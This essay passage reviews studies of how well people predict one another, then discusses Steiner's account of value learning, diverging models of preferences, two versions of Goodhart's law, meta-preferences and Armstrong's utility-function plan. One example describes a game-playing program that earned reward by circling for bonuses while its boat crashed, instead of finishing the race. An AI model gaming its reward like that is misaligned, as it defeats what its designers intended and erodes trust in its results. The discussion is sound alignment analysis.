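Steiner's claim is about common sense, so the most direct evidence comes from asking people to predict each other. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, asked each person to write down what they had been thinking at particular moments, and then asked the other to guess those thoughts. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, strangers scored about 20 on average, while close friends and married couples scored about 30 to 35.

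Knowing someone for longer does not always make predictions about them more accurate. In 2011, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jutta Mata and Peter Todd asked couples to predict each other's ratings of foods, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. Couples who had been together for about two years were right 42 per cent of the time, while those together for about forty years were right 37 per cent of the time. In 1997, William Swann and Michael Gill found that people became more confident in their knowledge of their partners as the relationship went on, but not more accurate.

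People predict broad patterns of behaviour more accurately. In 2008, Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl used portable recorders to sample students' daily lives. Friends and relatives were about as accurate as the students themselves in judging how often the students did things such as talking or watching television. People can also predict a group better than they predict themselves. In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported that 83 per cent of students expected to buy a daffodil in a charity sale. On average, the students thought 56 per cent of their peers would buy one, and 43 per cent of the students did.

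One well-known error is to give too much weight to character and too little to the situation. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk. On the way, they passed a man slumped in a doorway. Sixty-three per cent of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10 per cent of those who were late. Paula Pietromonaco and Richard Nisbett later found that people expected being late to make little difference, even after reading about a similar experiment.

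Predictions were even less accurate for Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which he first published in 1963. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students, who estimated on average that about 1 per cent of participants would continue to the highest level. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 did. Some critics argue that many participants suspected the shocks were fake, which would make their behaviour less surprising.

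Character is still of some use for prediction. Walter Mischel concluded in 1968 that personality scores rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what someone does in a particular situation. If half of a group will help a stranger and a personality test picks out half as likely helpers, a correlation of 0.3 means that the test classifies 65 per cent of the group correctly. Knowing the situation helps only slightly more. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects in several famous experiments, including Milgram's, correspond to correlations of about 0.4. Both kinds of information are more useful for predicting averages over many people or over many occasions in one person's life.

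Experiments like these probably make common-sense predictions look less accurate than they are. Psychologists ask questions on which people differ, or create situations in which intuition is likely to fail. They have little reason to test easy predictions, such as that a waiter will bring the menu. But if Andrews is right, many everyday predictions succeed without attributing beliefs and desires to anyone. To find out how much attributing them helps, researchers would have to compare it with simple rules about habits and roles on a representative sample of everyday predictions.

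### Predicting actions and identifying values

We can accurately predict what someone will do without knowing what they value. Someone who knows Milgram's results would expect a new participant to continue to the highest shock. But many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and protested as they obeyed, so it would be rash to conclude that they wanted to.

Models of risky choice have the same problem. In the Zurich data, a model that adjusted only the probability weights was 91 per cent complete, and adding a utility curve raised this to 95 per cent. An observer could so predict the average answers well while learning almost nothing about how much more people value larger sums. The curve might matter more with larger prizes, but these data do not show what its shape would be.

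Doctors need to know what patients value when the patients can no longer speak for themselves. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives predicted what treatment a patient would want in imagined situations. The representatives were right 68 per cent of the time, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make them more accurate. Some errors are unavoidable because patients' own answers can change over time, but being wrong about a third of the time is a high error rate for people whose task is to speak for the patient.

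## Where everyday models of values stop working

Relatives who speak for an unconscious patient usually know the patient's everyday life well, but may never have seen them make a decision about life support. Suppose one daughter thinks her mother cares most about being with her family, and the other thinks she cares most about being independent. For years, both correctly predict that their mother will drive over every Sunday, bring food she has cooked, and refuse to move to a distant care home. Then their mother has a stroke, and can live with her family only if they do everything for her. The daughters now disagree about what treatment she would want, although neither has changed her mind about what their mother cares about most.

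### Diverging tails

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018) starts from the statistical fact that even when two measures are strongly correlated, the person who scores highest on one usually doesn't score highest on the other. Suppose grip strength and arm strength both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9. In a city of a million people, the strongest grip will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. The expected arm strength of someone with that grip is 0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations above average, and about six people in the city will have stronger arms than that. "Strong" is a useful word for comparing a boxer with a frail pensioner, but it doesn't determine who is the strongest person in the city.

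Alexander thinks "happy" works the same way. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries rank highest. Latin American countries rank highest for positive emotion, and African countries for a sense of meaning. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But people who learned the word from clear cases like these may have learned slightly different concepts, and may not notice until someone asks whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

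Alexander then compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. A passenger can take any line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Utilitarians and religious believers likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. But if they could rearrange the universe, some utilitarians would fill it with creatures feeling nothing but euphoria, and some believers would fill it with hymns. Alexander admits that this goes beyond diverging tails, because the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas the believer would find the utilitarian's ideal universe abominable. His own intuitions follow all the theories at once, so the ideal universe of any one theory seems wrong to him.

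Alexey Guzey objects in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* that meaning and positive emotion conflict in ordinary life too, because the most meaningful lives consist of struggling against adversity. He calls the two perfectly negatively correlated, which seems too strong, since a prisoner may have little of either. But if he is even partly right, people's concepts of happiness diverge in much more ordinary situations than Alexander supposes.

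### Domains of validity and the ten models of a meal

A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which we can trust its answers. Steiner gives two accounts of it in the fourth post of his series. In the first, the model comes with a warning, as when a physics teacher says not to use Newton's mechanics above a tenth of the speed of light. In the second, we compare many models, trust them where they broadly agree, and trust them less as they diverge. For a preference, we would compare similar models of a person, each using a variation on that preference.

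Warnings are easier to use, but someone has to know where they apply. Physicists can work out where Newton's mechanics fails because they have Einstein's. The daughters have no deeper theory of their mother, but they can compare their models of her and notice that the models disagree about the stroke. The result depends on which models they compare. If they included one in which their mother wants the opposite of everything she does, the models would disagree everywhere. Steiner's restriction to similar models excludes this one, but the observer still has to judge what counts as similar.

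People use these models both to predict what someone will do and to infer what that person wants. Two models may always predict the same behaviour but imply different preferences in some situations. Steiner counts those situations as outside the models' domain of validity, so an observer can't conclude from successful predictions that a model is still within it.

He illustrates the temptation to leave the domain with ten models of someone's taste in food, which score meals out of 10. Nine of them give an unfamiliar meal a 2, and the last gives it 1,000. Suppose the alternative is a familiar meal that all ten score 7:

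| | Unfamiliar meal | Familiar meal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Nine 2s and one 1,000 | Ten 7s |
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 |
| Median | 2 | 7 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 |

Anyone who goes by the mean score will order the unfamiliar meal. That is reasonable if exactly one model is true and all are equally likely. The meal is then like a lottery ticket that pays €1,000 one time in ten and €2 otherwise, which is worth far more on average than a certain €7. Steiner rejects this reasoning because he thinks there is no true model. If he is right, the 1,000 is an absurdly high number produced by one way of describing the diner, not a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth that much. He would therefore give more weight to pessimistic scores, or lower a meal's score when the models disagree.

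Someone who believes in True Values could also refuse the meal. A score of 1,000 out of 10 suggests that the model has broken down, and if the believer thinks its chance of being right is below about 1 in 200, the expected score of the unfamiliar meal falls below 7. But the believer has to justify caution by doubting the model that gave the extreme score, whereas Steiner can be cautious even when he has no reason to think that model is worse than the others.

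The mean also requires comparing scores between models, which nobody knows how to do. Steiner mentions this only as an open problem. As with two people's utilities, we can multiply all of one model's scores by a positive number without changing the preferences they describe. If we divide the odd model's scores by 1,000, the unfamiliar meal averages 1.9 and the familiar one 6.3, so the mean now favours the familiar meal. The median favours the same meal before and after the change. But the median isn't always cautious. If nine models score a meal 8 and the tenth gives it −1,000 because it might be poisonous, the median is still 8.

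### Two versions of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) analyse how this happens when someone optimises a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. The usual version of the law in value learning is that a machine's proxy for our values will depart from our True Values once the machine optimises it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers typically describe other AI failures similarly, as a mismatch between the utility function a machine learned and the one people intended.

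Steiner calls this version "Absolute Goodhart". In his replacement, "Relative Goodhart", one model of our values departs from other models, especially those that seem obvious to us when we reason in words. He makes the same substitution in the standard mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Usual version | With Steiner's substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The option that scores highest on the proxy probably owes part of its score to error | The option that scores highest on one model probably owes part of its score to quirks of that model |
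| Extremal | Very high proxy scores occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal | Very high scores on one model occur in unusual conditions, where other models no longer agree with it |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy without helping the goal | An action raises the score on one model without raising it on others |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | Someone with different aims exploits one model |

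The simplest form of the regressional mechanism is

M = G + noise,

where M is the proxy and G the goal. Suppose both G and the noise follow bell curves, and the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of G. An option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy will then be only 8 points above average on the goal, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure. It also explains why the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms.

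Alexander's train lines are closer to the extremal mechanism. In Steiner's example, two people look after their health, but one wants to be healthy in a general sense and the other wants to keep their organs in good condition. With present medicine they make the same choices, but if surgeons could replace most of the body with better machinery, the first might accept and the second might refuse. An observer who knew only one person's life so far could explain it by either goal.

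The causal mechanism can occur without futuristic surgery. A strong painkiller can make a patient feel well without improving the state of their body, so it raises the score on a model in which the patient wants to feel well and leaves the score unchanged on a model in which the patient wants to be healthy. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial mechanism with the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

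In easy cases, Steiner's change makes no practical difference. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting the same three bonuses while the boat crashed and caught fire. Any sensible model of the programmers implies that they wanted the boat to finish the race, so we can call this a failure without deciding whether True Values exist. The two versions differ when sensible models disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, because the usual version implies that there is a hidden answer and Steiner's does not.

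Steiner considers his version more useful because we can compare models with one another, but can't compare them with True Values that nobody knows. This advantage is limited because we can compare only the models we have. Ten models that all overlook a nut allergy will agree about a meal that contains nuts. Past agreement also doesn't guarantee agreement under pressure. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, makes the general point that a measure's correlation with its target doesn't guarantee that further improving the measure will keep improving the target.

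### Preferences about how to be modelled

Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar. He thinks of dancing as one of the activities that make up his day, like playing computer games or taking the bus, but of the taste of sugar as a momentary sensation, like the feel of sandpaper. A machine that modelled him only in terms of sensations might reach a conclusion that is obviously wrong to him, that he should never go dancing because he could stay at home and eat sugar continually.

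A more detailed model of the man's life might include both preferences and weigh them correctly. But Steiner doesn't want an observer to use the most detailed model possible, since it might imply that the man wanted whatever he did, or that he wants to obey the laws of physics. An observer therefore has to decide how much detail to use before working out what the man prefers. To decide this, Steiner suggests consulting the man's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should infer, model or reconcile his preferences. For example, a smoker might ask her friends to treat her cravings as a weakness, or someone might want a machine to avoid situations where models of their values conflict.

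Meta-preferences can supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't provide. But an observer has to learn them from what people say and do, and needs some model of people to interpret that evidence. Steiner accepts this circularity. He says one has to start somewhere, and that even choosing to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution is such a starting point.

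The values an observer attributes to someone can depend on which evidence the observer trusts first. Suppose a man says that people should take him at his word, but in practice he judges everyone, including himself, by their actions. An observer who starts by trusting his statements will learn that his statements are what count, while one who starts with his behaviour will learn that behaviour does. Because each finds their own method confirmed, they may go on attributing different values to him however long they watch.

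Circular learning can still succeed. Adults explain new words to a child using other words, and children who start with different words end up speaking the same language. Nobody has shown that observers who start with different models of people would also come to attribute similar values to them. Steiner says we need to understand the process better and make sure its results are sensible, but judging what is sensible also depends on our meta-preferences.

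### A range of values or a single utility function

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner concludes that a machine learning human values would do well enough if it ended up anywhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that one can reasonably attribute to people, rather than at a single target, provided that it also respected their meta-preferences and was careful about unfamiliar conditions. In a dissertation on "pluralistic alignment", Taylor Sorensen similarly rejects the assumption that preferences are uniform, and stresses that they vary within individuals as well as between them.

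One cautious design is the "quantiliser", which chooses at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of ordinary plans instead of searching for the best plan of all. It is less likely to pick a plan that scores well only because the model fails, but it also gives up some real improvements. Steiner doesn't think we would miss a perfect world by staying where models agree, because he thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in the strangest conditions. Someone who believes in True Values would have less reason to be reassured, because the best world by that standard might be one about which our present models disagree.

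Armstrong agrees that behaviour doesn't determine a person's values, but he wants to build a single utility function anyway. Steiner reviews his plan in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). The plan begins with "partial preferences", simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. A smoker imagining a party might prefer having a cigarette to going without, but also prefer not to have that desire. The second preference is on a higher level because it concerns the first. Armstrong would sort the partial preferences by level and combine them from the top down, using each level to revise the method for combining the next. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving could thus reduce the weight given to it. The result would be a utility function over whole histories of the world.

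A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* suggested that Armstrong wants a utility function because a machine that maximises one is in "reflective equilibrium", meaning roughly that examining its goals would not lead it to change them. A fuzzy range of values might lack this stability. But Armstrong's procedure would resolve conflicts and fill gaps that the person had never settled, so a different reasonable procedure could produce a different function. Armstrong acknowledges that his method leaves many choices open and aims for an acceptable result rather than a uniquely correct one, which puts him closer to Steiner than their attitudes to utility functions suggest.

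Steiner's main criticism is that the plan doesn't explain how to do the hardest part. To extract a partial preference, a machine must already know which mental model the person is using. In another discussion, a commenter doubted that people always have such a model beforehand. Someone asked to choose between tea and coffee may invent one on the spot, and the wording of the question may influence it. Armstrong replied that the person's tastes, general liking for pleasure and meta-preferences might still determine the answer. That is plausible for drinks, but less so for choices the person has never considered.

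Steiner also warned that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. This seems to count against his own later reliance on meta-preferences. He could answer that Armstrong's plan collects these statements one at a time, without an overall model of the person to keep them consistent, whereas he would infer meta-preferences from such a model. But that answer would depend on the model, and Steiner lists how to elicit meta-preferences from models as an unsolved problem.

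### Conflicting preferences

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that one could drop the word "model" from most of Steiner's argument and simply say that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. His example was the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. Byrnes wants to save lives and to avoid killing, but here he can't do both.

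Steiner accepted the rephrasing but thought it could mislead, because people with very different theories of the mind talk about conflicting preferences. He particularly wanted to avoid the idea that each preference is a small agent that bargains with the others, as if his wish to save people and his wish not to kill could agree that he should push the lever one way for a while and then the other. Byrnes replied that he had only been drawing a parallel between how a machine might model people and how motivation works inside a brain.

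Byrnes's wording is simpler and describes the trolley problem well, since most people feel the conflict. It works less well when the person feels no conflict. Someone who has never imagined replacing their organs with machinery may have no conflicting preferences about it, yet two good models of that person can give opposite answers.

### New technology and values that extend to new cases

A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* argued that the future will differ from the past, particularly if machines invent new technologies, so sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar. A machine that avoided unfamiliar conditions would then have no options left. Doing nothing wouldn't help, because the world would change anyway.

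Steiner's second account of a domain of validity is a partial reply, since it depends on whether models agree, not whether the situation is new. A vaccine against a new disease is unfamiliar, but nearly every model of what people want rates it as good. The models will also disagree less about some options than others, so a cautious machine could still rank them. But if the models disagree strongly about every option, the machine can't choose between them by caution alone.

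*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, explains why people so often agree about new cases. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He didn't learn this from watching the cousin avoid scorpions. He inferred it from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health. In de Font-Reaulx's view, people value most things for their expected effects on other things they value, so an observer can infer some values from others. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

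V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ.

Suppose a woman called Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that a vaccine would reduce her chance of flu from 20 to 5 per cent. Its impact is

(−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = 15.

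If she dislikes injections enough to give one a value of −3, being vaccinated is worth 12 to her. An observer who knew these figures could predict that she would want the vaccine even if nobody had offered it to her before. They could also predict that she would refuse it if she thought she was already immune, because the impact would be zero and only the −3 would remain. A utility function that assigned 12 to being vaccinated would give the same ranking in the first case, but wouldn't record why she wanted the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx argues that value-learning methods built on such functions therefore miss an easy way to extend her values to new cases, including disasters that have never happened.

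This is a good reason to think observers can still predict people when conditions change, and it identifies which new cases should be easy. A new vaccine or an unprecedented flood affects things people already have clear preferences about. The formula is less helpful when a new case separates things that have always gone together. It also assumes that a person's values add up on one scale. De Font-Reaulx cites research on value in the brain to support this, but Hayden and Niv's criticisms show that the evidence is less conclusive than he suggests. He also leaves open whether a machine should act on values that rest on false beliefs, such as a man's wish to smoke because he thinks smoking is harmless.

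Steiner mentions destructive uploading, a hypothetical procedure that would destroy a person's brain while scanning it and then run a copy on a computer. Miriam wants to survive, and so far her body, memories and personality have always survived together. The formula gives uploading a very low value if she values her body's survival for its own sake, but may give it a high one if she values the survival of her memories and personality. She would have wanted the flu vaccine in either case. Steiner suspects that the same person might reach different conclusions on questions like this after reading the same books in a different order.
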